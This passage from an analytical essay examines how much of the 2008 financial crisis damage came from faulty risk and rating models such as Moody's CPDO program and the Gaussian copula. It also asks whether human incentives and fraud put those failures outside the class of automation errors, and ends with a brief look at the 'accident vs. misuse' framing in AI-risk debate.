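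Moody's model had a coding error, but it also had faulty assumptions that would have made the ratings wrong even without the error. S&P's ratings of the Rembrandt notes failed because of wrong inputs, which its staff partly recognized before the councils bought any of the notes.

Senior managers at Moody's were among those who knew about the bug, and the SEC concluded that committee members believed they could break the rules undetected. The executive who certified Moody's procedures to the SEC in June 2007 didn't know what the committee had done.

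Investors in Europe lost money on the misrated notes, and Moody's share price and reputation suffered. CPDOs did not cause any bank failures or government rescues.

An analyst and a few programmers fixed the coding error within weeks of its discovery, as the boundedness claim would predict. The wrong ratings lasted almost a year longer, until premiums rose so far that Moody's could downgrade the notes without giving the real reason. The public found out about the error only because somebody leaked the documents.

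## How much of the damage came from the models

People often confuse three sums. Investors lost less than $1 billion on the notes that Moody's misrated because of its coding error, and hundreds of billions on mortgage CDOs. Estimates of the total damage from the crisis run to trillions, but they mostly measure things other than bond losses.

A credit loss is money that a borrower owed and never paid. If a homeowner defaults on a $200,000 mortgage and the lender recovers $120,000 by selling the house, the credit loss is $80,000. A write-down is a cut in the value a firm records for something it owns. If nobody wants to buy a bond one month, a bank might write it down by far more than the credit losses behind it, then reverse part of the cut later. Lost output is the value of goods and services that the economy would have produced without the crisis but didn't. It doesn't appear in any company's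 accounts, so economists have to estimate it by guessing what would have happened otherwise.

### Write-downs by firm

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted $520 billion in write-downs announced by financial firms worldwide. They date the main figures to October 2008, though some entries run to January 2009. Mortgage CDOs accounted for $218 billion of the total, or 42 percent, ordinary mortgage bonds for $85 billion, and corporate debt for $53 billion.

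The table gives some of the firms, in billions of dollars.

| Firm | Write-downs on mortgage CDOs | All write-downs | CDO share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 34.1 | 55.4 | 62% |
| AIG | 33.2 | 66.9 | 50% |
| Merrill Lynch | 26.1 | 55.1 | 47% |
| UBS | 21.9 | 37.8 | 58% |
| Morgan Stanley | 7.8 | 17.4 | 45% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.3 | 12.1 | 11% |
| Lehman Brothers | 0.2 | 9.0 | 2% |
| Goldman Sachs | none listed | 7.2 | 0% |

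The first four firms took more than half of all write-downs on mortgage CDOs. Three of them needed government money, and Merrill Lynch sold itself to Bank of America the weekend Lehman failed. So the losses from the worst models fell on a few very large companies.

By contrast, Lehman had written down only $200 million on mortgage CDOs by June 2008, its last announcement in the data, yet its bankruptcy set off the worst of the panic. Commercial property contributed much more to its failure. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government seized a week before Lehman's bankruptcy, got into trouble mainly through mortgages they had bought or guaranteed.

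Estimates of write-downs also change quickly. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected $1.4 trillion of losses on American loans and securities. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2009 it raised that to $2.7 trillion, or about $4.1 trillion with European and Japanese assets included. The IMF had combined forecasts of loan defaults with the market prices of securities, which were near their lowest. Six months later prices had recovered, and the IMF cut its $4.1 trillion estimate to about $3.4 trillion.

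### What the bonds lost in the end

In *Collateral Damage* (2012), Cordell, Huang and Williams identified 727 publicly traded mortgage CDOs from 1999 to 2007, worth $641 billion when new. They estimated that investors would eventually lose $420 billion of principal, or 65 percent.

By March 2011, 213 of the deals had ended. Cordell and colleagues added up what investors had received from these and counted the rest as lost, $161 billion out of $208 billion. For the 514 deals still running, they valued the remaining bonds with default models and market prices, then used each deal's rules to work out how much each tranche would get. They expected these deals to lose $258 billion out of $433 billion. About 71 percent of the total loss had already happened by then, so errors in the forecast can't change the total much.

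Losses were much higher on later CDOs. Investors lost 20 to 29 percent on those issued from 1999 to 2003, 44 percent on those issued in 2004, and 84 percent on those issued in 2007.

Ordinary mortgage bonds rated AAA lost far less than CDOs with the same rating. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA mortgage bonds issued by private firms up to 2008 had lost 2.3 percent on average by 2013, and that those backed by subprime loans did particularly well. Cordell and colleagues put the average loss on the senior AAA tranches of CDOs made in 2006 and 2007 from BBB bonds at over 70 percent.

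The final losses therefore confirm that the Depression test for mortgage bonds held up much better than the CDO group's calculation.

But $420 billion overstates what the CDOs cost society as a whole, for several reasons.

- About $201 billion of the CDOs' collateral was synthetic, meaning that the CDO had sold credit default swaps on mortgage bonds instead of buying them. When those bonds failed, whoever had bought the protection gained what the CDO lost. If synthetic and real collateral lost money at the same rate, about $130 billion of the $420 billion went to the other side of the bet.
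- Arrangers put most of the lower-rated CDO tranches into other CDOs, so the same defaults could wipe out principal in two or three deals and enter the total each time.
- A CDO doesn't create a credit loss on its own. If a homeowner defaults, somebody loses the money whether or not a bank has repackaged the loan.

Cordell and colleagues traced 5,496 subprime bonds rated BBB and found that they appeared in CDOs 36,901 times, whole, in part or through swaps. This turned $64 billion of bonds into $140 billion of collateral. The extra $76 billion consisted entirely of side bets on the same bonds, and it existed because the rating models let arrangers turn it into AAA tranches.

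So the models' direct effect was mostly to multiply the bets on subprime mortgages and to place a large share of them with firms that thought the bets were safe. This moved losses from one investor to another, which could still do real harm because the winners' gains weren't available to AIG or Citigroup.

### Estimates of lost output

The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In *How Bad Was It?*, Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013) put the lost output at $6 trillion to $14 trillion in 2012 dollars, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. The total equals 40 to 90 percent of what the country produced in 2007.

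They estimated the path the economy would have followed without a crisis, subtracted actual output up to 2012, forecast when output would return to that path, and discounted later losses by 3.5 percent a year. The answer depends heavily on the path. They first assumed that output per person would have kept growing by 2.1 percent a year, as it had from 1984 to 2007. But the population was aging, and a path based on growth per working-age adult is lower. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the economy's potential, with the effects of the recession removed, is lower still.

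They also accounted for the record oil price of 2008. In their model, the oil shock alone would have caused a mild recession, with unemployment rising to 6.5 percent. If so, the financial crisis caused only the remaining losses.

| Assumed path without a crisis | Lost output, no oil recession | Lost output beyond an oil recession |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth per person | $13.7 trillion | $11.7 trillion |
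| Steady growth per working-age adult | $10.9 trillion | $9.0 trillion |
| Congressional Budget Office potential | $7.7 trillion | $6.0 trillion |

In all of these cases, output returns to its old path by about 2021, which on the two higher lines required growth near 4 percent in 2013 and 2014. The economy grew little more than 2 percent a year for the rest of the decade, so the estimate was probably too low by its own method. When Atkinson and colleagues used professional forecasters' slower growth rates instead, they got $9.9 trillion to $25.2 trillion.

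In *The Financial Crisis at 10* (2018), San Francisco Fed economists Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein concluded that output was unlikely ever to return to its pre-crisis trend. They estimated the lifetime loss at about $70,000 per American, or about $23 trillion for 325 million people.

Other estimates use different definitions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the research in *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) and gave a range from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, arrived at $12.8 trillion by including output that the country would have lost without government intervention. Atkinson and colleagues object that nobody lost that output.

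Their alternative estimate starts from consumer spending, which was 8.4 percent below the level the old trend implied, or roughly $5,000 a year for each working-age adult. If people cut back because they expected to be permanently poorer by that amount, the present value of the loss at a 3.5 percent interest rate is $5,000 × 1.035 / 0.035, or about $148,000 each. With different interest rates, the national total is between $15 trillion and $30 trillion. But some of the spending before 2007 relied on borrowing against houses whose prices could not last, so part of the drop would have come anyway. These figures measure the same loss as lost output, so adding the two together would count it twice.

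The largest estimates are for the whole world. In his speech *The $100 Billion Question* (2010), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that world output in 2009 was about $4 trillion lower than it would have been without the crisis. He put the present value of the loss at $60 trillion to $200 trillion if much of that gap never closed. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the shortfall outside the United States up to 2012 at $8.1 trillion, with no forecast of later losses. They left it out of their total because they weren't sure that the American crisis had caused all of it.

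Haldane's range is useful mainly for showing how much the estimate depends on whether the losses are permanent. The rest of this section uses $6 trillion to $14 trillion, which covers one country over a limited period and is more likely too low than too high.

### How the losses grew

Fourteen trillion dollars is 33 times the $420 billion finally lost on mortgage CDOs, and $6 trillion is 14 times that loss. The stock market can lose far more than $420 billion without causing a crisis of this kind. GAO notes that researchers don't class the 1987 crash or the collapse of technology shares in 2000 and 2001 as banking crises, because neither put severe strain on the financial system. In 2007 the losses fell on firms that had borrowed heavily, and the damage grew beyond those losses.

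1. **Borrowing.** Suppose a bank owns $100 of assets, has borrowed $96 and has $4 of its own capital. It loses $2 on mortgage CDOs. Its assets have fallen by only 2 percent, but half of its capital is gone, and it now has $49 of assets for every dollar of capital instead of $25.
2. **Short-term funding.** Many firms paid for long-lasting bonds with loans that lenders could decline to renew within days. The borrower usually pledged the bonds as collateral. If a lender that used to advance $98 against a $100 bond decides to advance only $90, the borrower has to find $8 immediately, even if the bond is still paying.
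3. **Runs.** Lenders knew that somebody held bad tranches but not who, so they withdrew from sound firms too. After Lehman's bankruptcy, a money market fund that held a small amount of Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors in full. Investors then pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, most of which had no such losses.
4. **Forced sales.** To return to $25 of assets per dollar of capital, the bank in the example has to sell $48 of assets. If it gets 3 percent less than their recorded value, it loses another $1.44 and has only 56 cents of capital left. Other firms owning the same assets have to record the lower price. Limits based on value-at-risk added to the selling, and AIG's collateral calls drained it of cash in the same weeks.
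5. **Less credit and less spending.** Banks short of capital lent less and charged more. Companies put off investment, and people who had lost savings or feared for their jobs stopped buying. US output fell by nearly 5 percent between the end of 2007 and mid-2009, and employers cut more than 8.7 million jobs.

Buyers' lack of information made the fourth step worse for mortgage CDOs. In *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*, Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2013) describe a market in which trading practically stopped, and the few sales seemed to happen well below what the securities were worth. They suggest that owners knew more about a CDO's contents than buyers did. Buyers then assume that anything on offer is bad and bid low, so owners of better tranches refuse to sell.

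Although panic pushed prices down, the write-downs also reflected real losses. In October 2008 the IMF put losses on mortgage CDOs at about $290 billion, and Cordell and colleagues' later estimate was over $100 billion higher. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same securities, but they give little support to the idea that CDO holders suffered mostly from a temporary lack of buyers. That idea fits AAA mortgage bonds much better.

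Spending would have fallen even without the runs. American households lost $16 trillion of net worth between the third quarter of 2007 and early 2009, as house and share prices fell. Someone who had planned to borrow against their house to buy a car could no longer do so, even from a healthy bank. This part of the recession came directly from the housing market, so better CDO models would have reduced it only by making the housing boom smaller.

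### The crisis with better models

If the agencies had used a correlation of about 0.8 instead of S&P's 0.3, hardly any of a CDO made from BBB bonds could have been rated AAA, and almost nobody would have assembled one. This matters because CDOs bought 88 to 92 percent of all BBB subprime bonds from 2002 until subprime lending shut down.

Without CDOs, lenders would have needed other buyers for their BBB bonds, which made up only about 3 percent of subprime bonds by value. If new buyers had demanded an extra 5 percentage points of interest on that 3 percent, the average cost of funding a subprime mortgage would have risen by 0.15 points. A borrower who paid 8 percent would barely have noticed. CDOs also bought most of the A and AA tranches, so the full increase would have been larger, but higher interest alone probably would not have ended the boom.

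Stricter buyers could have had a bigger effect than more expensive credit. The specialists whom the CDOs replaced could refuse to buy until the arranger improved the pool of mortgages. If those specialists had remained in charge, some of the worst loans of 2006 might not have been funded, and there would have been no synthetic CDOs to double the bets. Nobody has a good estimate of how much smaller the boom would have been.

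Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) doubt that the damage would have been much smaller without the models' errors. In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, they argue that the crisis stemmed mainly from a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Securitization was decades old, investors had plenty of data about the loans, and the firms closest to the mortgage business lost the most, which would be surprising if insiders had been knowingly selling bad investments to outsiders. Anyone who believed prices would rise had good reason to lend, with or without CDOs. They make an exception for CDOs, whose top-rated tranches suffered heavy losses when those of ordinary mortgage bonds did not.

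Evidence from 2005 supports the view that investors' beliefs about house prices contributed to the damage. Cordell and colleagues quote a report from that year in which Lehman's analysts warned that new BBB subprime bonds risked downgrades if house price growth merely slowed to 5 percent. Investors had access to this warning and still bought the bonds. A model with the right correlation would have correctly estimated the effects of a slowdown, but its users would still have thought a slowdown unlikely.

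Other countries had housing busts with hardly any mortgage CDOs. Irish house prices fell by about half after 2007. Irish banks had lent heavily to property developers and home buyers and kept the loans on their books, and the state put about €64 billion into the banks. Spanish prices fell by about a third, and in 2012 Spain borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to support its banks. In *A Preliminary Report on the Sources of Ireland's Banking Crisis*, Regling and Watson (2010) acknowledged global influences but called the crisis "home-made" in crucial ways.

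The Irish and Spanish cases show that banks can fail through property lending without using a Gaussian copula. They are weaker evidence about how much the models mattered worldwide, because Irish and Spanish banks depended on foreign lenders, who pulled back partly because of the panic in the United States. Without that panic, the two busts might have been slower and cost less.

Banking crises can happen without risk models. GAO's list of American banking crises includes the panics of 1873, 1893 and 1907, which happened long before computers. GAO reports that the 2007 crisis followed the same pattern as many earlier ones, with a boom in the price of some asset and a build-up of debt. But these crises were decades apart, so they don't show that one would have happened in 2007 without the models.

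There would probably have been a housing bust and a recession whichever models the rating agencies had used. The case for blaming the models is much stronger for the panic that followed, because the CDO write-downs were concentrated in a few firms whose failure would have threatened the rest. But better models would not have saved Lehman, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

Wrong models did not produce all of the CDO losses either. In *The Front Men of Wall Street*, Chernenko (2017) found that managers with no other business to protect tended to fill CDOs with weak securities from the bank that had arranged the deal, and that these did significantly worse than securities that looked the same on paper. Rating committees also enlarged the AAA tranches by hand. Steph Miller, whose research is summarized in the Mercatus Center's *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*,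 argues that regulation may have encouraged the growth of the CDO market and contributed to the distress of large banks. The capital rules that favored AAA bonds fit this argument, but they could do harm on this scale only because the ratings were wrong.

### Assigning the trillions

Even if the crisis would not have happened without the model errors, that does not make them responsible for all the damage, because the same can be true of other causes. AIG would not have needed a rescue if its model had been right about the tranches, and it would not have needed one in September 2008 if its contracts had not required collateral. Blaming each cause for the whole rescue would assign 200 percent of the blame.

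Counting only direct losses avoids this problem, since every dollar lost can be traced to a particular bond. But it leaves out the damage from the runs and the recession, which is unreasonable because the losses spread beyond the investors who bought the bonds.

A compromise is to attribute a share of the damage to the models. One option is to use the share of write-downs, which has at least been measured, at 42 percent. Another is to divide the damage equally among the six causes GAO lists: loose lending, bets on rising house prices, faulty rating models, weak regulation, government housing policy and cheap credit. That would attribute one-sixth, or about 17 percent, to the models. GAO lists the causes "in no particular order", so the only reason to weight them equally is that we don't know their relative importance. Still, the difference between the two figures shows how much the estimate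 depends on the method.

| How to assign the damage | Amount for model error |
|---|---|
| All of the lost US output | $6–14 trillion |
| The mortgage CDOs' 42% share of write-downs | $2.5–5.9 trillion |
| One of six equal causes | $1.0–2.3 trillion |
| Direct losses on mortgage CDOs | up to $0.42 trillion |

The 42 percent share is probably too high for lost output, because it is a figure about banks, and the recession also came from falling house prices. If half of the lost output came through the financial panic and half through households' own losses, and mortgage CDOs account for 42 percent of the panic, the models' share would be about a fifth, or $1.3 trillion to $2.9 trillion. The even split is a guess. An economist who thinks the panic mattered more could defend a share twice as large, and Foote, Gerardi and Willen's argument implies a much smaller one. But the models' share would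 have to fall to about 7 percent of the lowest estimate of lost output to be as small as the direct losses.

The models' share of the damage also depends on whose mistake the house price forecast was. Under the definition used here, a wrong forecast entered into a program is a model error, and including it would raise the share considerably. But Irish bankers made the same mistake about their own market, and American home buyers made it without consulting any model. Blaming the software for a belief that nearly everyone held would make it responsible for most of the housing boom, which the evidence doesn't support. The evidence seems to support attributing at most a low single-digit number of trillions to the models, for the errors in default rates and correlations that concentrated so many bad bets in so few firms.

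## Whether human incentives put these failures in a different class

In each of the six cases, someone was making money while the model was wrong. A defender of the boundedness claim can say that greed caused the crisis, that computers were only the tool, and that the crisis should be grouped with fraud rather than software failures. Whether this reply works depends on what people believed at the time and on how one separates fraud from software failure. The table lists the answers to the five questions.

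| Model | What it decided, and who could overrule it | Fault | Who knew | Who lost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage scoring | Approval and price of loans; managers set the cutoffs | Old data, rosy house prices, false entries | Some lenders, while they were lending | Bondholders and borrowers | Buyers refused the loans in 2007 |
| Gaussian copula | Tranche values and hedges; traders could adjust inputs but not easily change models | One correlation for all, joint disasters too rare | Most of the quants interviewed before the crisis | The banks and hedge funds that traded | Nothing; desks patched it and kept it |
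| Ratings of mortgage CDOs | Size of the AAA tranche; committees usually enlarged it | Default rates and correlation far too low | Separate groups each knew a part by early 2007 | Bondholders | Buyers left in 2007 |
| AIG's swap model | Which tranches to insure; a committee could refuse | Trust in ratings, too mild a recession, no estimate of collateral | Managers doubted new loans in 2005 | AIG's shareholders, with public money at risk | The rescue of September 2008 |
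| Value-at-risk at UBS | Trading limits and capital; managers could cap positions | Tranches treated as company bonds | Researchers and auditors knew parts by mid-2007 | UBS's shareholders, with public money at risk | The losses of 2007 |
| Moody's CPDO program | Ratings; a committee could depart from it | A coding error and mild assumptions | An analyst and a committee, from January 2007 | Investors in the notes | A repair in February 2007, downgrades from January 2008 |

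In all six cases, a person could overrule the software, and somebody knew part of what was wrong before most of the losses occurred. Moody's was the only case in which anyone found a coding error that mattered, and the only one in which anyone repaired the fault before the market collapsed.

The cases differ mainly in whether the people running the model wanted the answer it gave. Lenders, the agencies rating mortgage CDOs and Moody's CPDO committee passed the losses on to investors, and in all three cases people falsified inputs, inflated the results or hid an error. AIG, UBS and the trading desks took the first losses themselves. Nobody there seems to have inflated the numbers on purpose, although the desks used a model they distrusted. Six cases can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with people mostly misrepresenting risks that someone else will bear.

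### What insiders did with their own money

Bonuses could tempt the people who packaged mortgages to sell bad bonds, but gave them no reason to overpay for their own houses. If they had known that the housing boom would end badly, they should have been careful with those houses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*. They sampled 400 midlevel managers from the registration list for the securitization industry's main conference in early 2006, and looked up every home these people had owned in public records.

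The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who didn't follow homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and their pay also rose during the boom, so higher income alone is unlikely to explain any difference between them and the managers. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners.

| | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
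|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| The same, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than either group in all three years, and they were no quicker to sell. Their homes also did significantly worse as investments over the decade. The gap in purchases was larger in Southern California, where the boom and bust were more extreme than in New York, though that comparison includes only 52 people. Year by year, the gap with the analysts is statistically significant only in 2005, and the gap with the lawyers isn't significant in any of the three years. So the evidence that the managers weren't cautious is stronger than the evidence that they were reckless.

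Cheng and colleagues point out that the managers were not subprime borrowers, so their houses are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. Some may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show. Bad incentives can also distort what people believe, so the pay system may be partly responsible even for a manager's honest mistakes. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) went further, saying their findings "cast doubt" on the view that Wall Street had knowingly ignored the risks. They also found that real estate lawyers did better with their homes than the managers, which suggests that somebody who looked carefully at property could have noticed signs of trouble.

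Evidence on chief executives supports the same conclusion. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that the heads of American banks did not sell their shares before the crisis and lost large sums when the shares fell. Banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake did no better than others and perhaps did worse. It is hard to explain why these executives would have kept their shares if they had expected a crash.

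Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) answered in *The Wages of Failure* that the executives' losses on their remaining shares have to be weighed against the money they had already taken out. By their count, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. In both cases this was more than the executives' shares had been worth at the start of the period.

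Both findings can be true of the same person. Suppose an executive owns $50 million of stock in 2000. Over the next eight years she receives $80 million in bonuses and sells $60 million of shares while the firm keeps granting her new ones. When the firm fails, her remaining shares, once worth $200 million, are worth nothing. She has lost $200 million from the peak but is still $90 million ahead of where she started. She had good reason to take risks, but if she had seen the bankruptcy coming, she would have sold the last $200 million of shares too. Bebchuk and his co-authors therefore show that pay rewarded risk-taking, but not that the executives knew their firms would fail. They also studied only two firms, one of which, Lehman, had hardly any losses on mortgage CDOs.

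People's statements are weaker evidence of their beliefs than their actions are. In August 2007, weeks after Goldman Sachs had demanded collateral, Cassano told investors that he couldn't see a reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose even $1 on the swaps. Cheng and colleagues quote this remark as a sign of biased beliefs, but he could have said it either because he believed it or because he was worried about the share price.

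### The evidence of fraud

John Griffin, who worked on several of the studies of ratings and loan files described earlier, thinks economists have badly underestimated the role of deliberate wrongdoing. In *Ten Years of Evidence* (2021), he argues that fraud and conflicts of interest were central to the crisis. He drew on more than 80 papers and on 11 banks' settlements with the US Justice Department, according to UT Austin's *Lending fraud could wreck economy again* (2020).

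Griffin's most damaging evidence concerns the investment banks that turned loans into bonds. They paid outside firms to check whether the loans met the lenders' own rules. Many didn't, but the banks included them anyway without telling investors the results. In the settlements the banks confirmed that people throughout their companies had known about the defects. Bond prices did not reflect the misreporting, so the buyers evidently did not know about it. The lenders who misreported most gained market share fastest until 2006, when early defaults began to ruin them. By Griffin's count, banks have paid at least $137 billion to settle claims over these securities.

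Some of this evidence is less conclusive than it sounds. A company may pay to end a lawsuit even if some of its claims are false, although the statements of fact that came with the settlements are harder to dismiss. Griffin also reports that house prices fell 32.5 percent in ZIP codes with a lot of fraud, compared with 5.4 percent in those with little, but lenders may have cheated most in places where prices would have crashed anyway. He admits that most studies in the field can't isolate cause and effect and that he relies on "abductive reasoning", or choosing the explanation that best fits the evidence. He also discloses that he owns a consulting firm that has worked for the government on these cases and another that is suing banks over mortgage fraud.

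Some banks bet against the BBB bonds, and the most reputable ones sold the most structured securities in the first half of 2007, just before the collapse. But banks also kept many of the securities they had created and took large losses that a bank that fully understood the risks would have avoided.

Griffin and Cheng's group disagree less than it seems, because they measured different kinds of knowledge. The house purchases are evidence of what insiders thought about house prices, and the due diligence reports of what they knew about particular loans. Someone could know that a loan file was false and consider it harmless, because while prices rose a borrower in trouble could sell the house or refinance. This would explain why people falsified data and then held on to the resulting bonds. This explanation probably fits most insiders until late 2006, but it fits poorly those who kept selling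 in 2007, when borrowers were already missing their first payments.

For the models, this means that many of the false inputs were deliberate, and that the wrong assumption about house prices was mostly sincere.

### Normal accident or deception

Sociologists have had a parallel argument using Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which are disasters in complex, tightly coupled systems. Such systems have no slack or buffers to stop one failure from causing the next.

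*The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (Guillén and Suárez, 2010) argues that American finance had become both complex and tightly coupled since the late 1990s. Large firms had set up semi-independent units, often in London, that designed products their own headquarters didn't understand. Rivals then copied the products without knowing their limits. The firms also borrowed more, until Lehman, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley each held assets worth over 30 times their capital, and they owned contracts they couldn't sell quickly. Lehman's bankruptcy affected more than 700,000 counterparties. Guillén and Suárez think that with less borrowing and a central market for derivatives, the system might have survived the housing bust even if it had remained as complex. They don't deny that bonuses rewarded recklessness or that arrangers exploited loopholes in the agencies' models.

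Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, treat the unusually high number of mortgage defaults as the component failure that set off interactions nobody in charge could control. They allow for wrongdoing but note how hard it is to label anyone a wrongdoer. Griffin reports that over 1,700 bankers went to prison after the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, while courts convicted one person of defrauding a bank after the 2008 crisis. Fewer people may have broken the law, but the Justice Department also preferred to fine companies and leave them to discipline their staff, which Griffin says the companies mostly didn't do.

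In another version of the theory, an accident can happen without any part failing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* describes 2008 as an accident in which separate innovations each did what their inventors wanted, but the innovations' by-products interacted. These innovations included a new type of mortgage, a new way to lend people their down payment and a new way to price the bonds.

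Perrow rejected the application of his theory to the crisis. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (Perrow, 2010), he grants that finance was complex and tightly coupled, but attributes the crisis to powerful people who knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and society. He says complexity and coupling only "made deception easier and the consequences more extensive." He also rejects the idea that bankers were victims of a mistaken worldview, because he thinks they had promoted it for their own benefit.

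His claim about what elites knew is the weak part of his argument. He supports it with a decade of deregulation and many unheeded warnings, which he calls anecdotal evidence. But a banker who heard a warning and dismissed it may not have known the risk was real, and the claim doesn't fit well with chief executives keeping their shares. It fits some of the models better than others. Moody's committee knew about the coding error and hid it, but UBS looks like a normal accident. Cheap internal funding, a crude substitute for missing prices, thin hedges and reports that left out hedged positions were each tolerable alone. Together they hid $50 billion of tranches from the people who were supposed to limit them.

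The two sides agree on the size of the damage. Perrow accepts that coupling spread the losses, and Harford (2011), in *What we can learn from a nuclear reactor*, reports that Perrow is convinced bankers and regulators should have studied safety engineering. That view is consistent with Perrow's reply, since a buffer absorbs a loss whether an honest mistake or a lie caused it. His theory may fit automated trading better. Min and Borch (2021), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, apply it to "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to each other within moments.

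### If an incentive disqualifies a case

Excluding any failure that somebody had an incentive to ignore would be a simple way to keep 2008 out of the class of automation errors. This rule would remove all six cases, because bonuses, fees or market share gave people such an incentive in each. It would also remove many failures that people routinely describe as software disasters.

Under the proposed rule, the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian was not an automation error. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent stops would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was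 thinking of closing the project.

If human incentives put the 2008 risk models in a different class from automation error, three other well-known cases would belong there too. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra pilot training. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its manufacturer told hospitals that this was impossible. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over false shortfalls in its accounting software, Horizon, and insisted for years that the software was reliable.

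A rule that excluded failures shaped by human incentives would still leave some cases. The trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a technician failed to install new code on one of its servers. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in 1996 because of code left over from an older rocket, and NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two teams' programs used different units. The Patriot battery failure at Dhahran probably belongs here too, though a strict judge might object that someone found it convenient to give the patch a low priority. Most organizations would rather not discover faults in their own software, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude almost every case.

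These eight cases are famous ones, not a random sample, but the way the rule divides them is suspicious. The four it keeps each ended in a single event that nobody could overlook, while three of the four it removes harmed people for months or years. An error usually lasts that long only if somebody has a reason not to look for it, so a rule that excludes such cases will leave a class of short failures, however long software failures usually last.

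### Narrower tests

A better rule would depend on what people did about the error. One version excludes a case if somebody knowingly exploited or concealed the error. Another excludes a case if the operators chose or kept the model because its error suited them.

| Case | Did anyone gain while it lasted? | Did anyone knowingly exploit or hide it? | Did operators want the wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
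| Mortgage scoring | Yes | Yes, with false data | Some did |
| Gaussian copula | Yes | Partly, by booking early profits | No, they wanted the standard one |
| Ratings of mortgage CDOs | Yes | Yes, arrangers did | Not at first, later in part |
| AIG's swap model | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Value-at-risk at UBS | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Moody's CPDO program | Yes | Yes, from January 2007 | Not the coding error |

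The test of exploitation doesn't separate the arranger's actions from those of the people responsible for the rating program. An arranger who searched for the worst bonds that the program would accept was at fault, but the program was still flawed, just as a software bug is still a bug after an attacker has used it. The test is more useful for dividing a case by date, since Moody's misrating of CPDOs was an honest error until January 2007 and a concealed one afterward.

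Whether something is an automation error depends by definition on what the operators intended, so asking whether they wanted the wrong answer is a more direct test. If somebody had offered them a correct model for free, AIG would surely have taken it, because it would have saved the company, and UBS had just as much to gain.

The quants whom the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears interviewed kept the copula because every other bank priced with it. They were not what the two call "model dopes", people who believe whatever a model produces. The trading desks would have refused a corrected model for the same reason they would have refused a different wrong one, which is that other banks weren't using it.

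The rating agencies are the hardest to classify. S&P picked its correlation of 0.3 before mortgage bonds dominated CDOs, and nobody has shown that it wanted too low a number. Later, it considered the effect on its business when deciding when to update the program, so by then it might well have rejected a correct model. CDOs issued in those later years lost the most. But the investors and regulators who relied on the ratings never wanted a wrong answer. Whether the later losses count as automation error therefore depends on whether one considers the agency that ran the program or the people who acted on its output.

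Under this test, the failures at AIG, UBS and the copula desks still count as automation error, as do the early CDO ratings and the CPDO ratings up to January 2007. The test excludes the false loan files, the AAA tranches that committees enlarged by hand, and the ratings that Moody's knew were wrong. Incentives therefore exclude some of the damage but not whole cases, except perhaps the scoring programs at the lenders who cheated most.

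### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study AI risk have run into the same difficulty. They often sort risks into accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that most serious risks fit neither description. Calling a disaster an accident excuses careless developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen it, and calling it misuse suggests that somebody meant to cause it, though hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, which fairly describes the people on a CDO desk in 2006.

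Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident." Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that it's still useful to know whether the people who started a system wanted the outcome. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper on mistakes, said that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded as if no one had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but maintained that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

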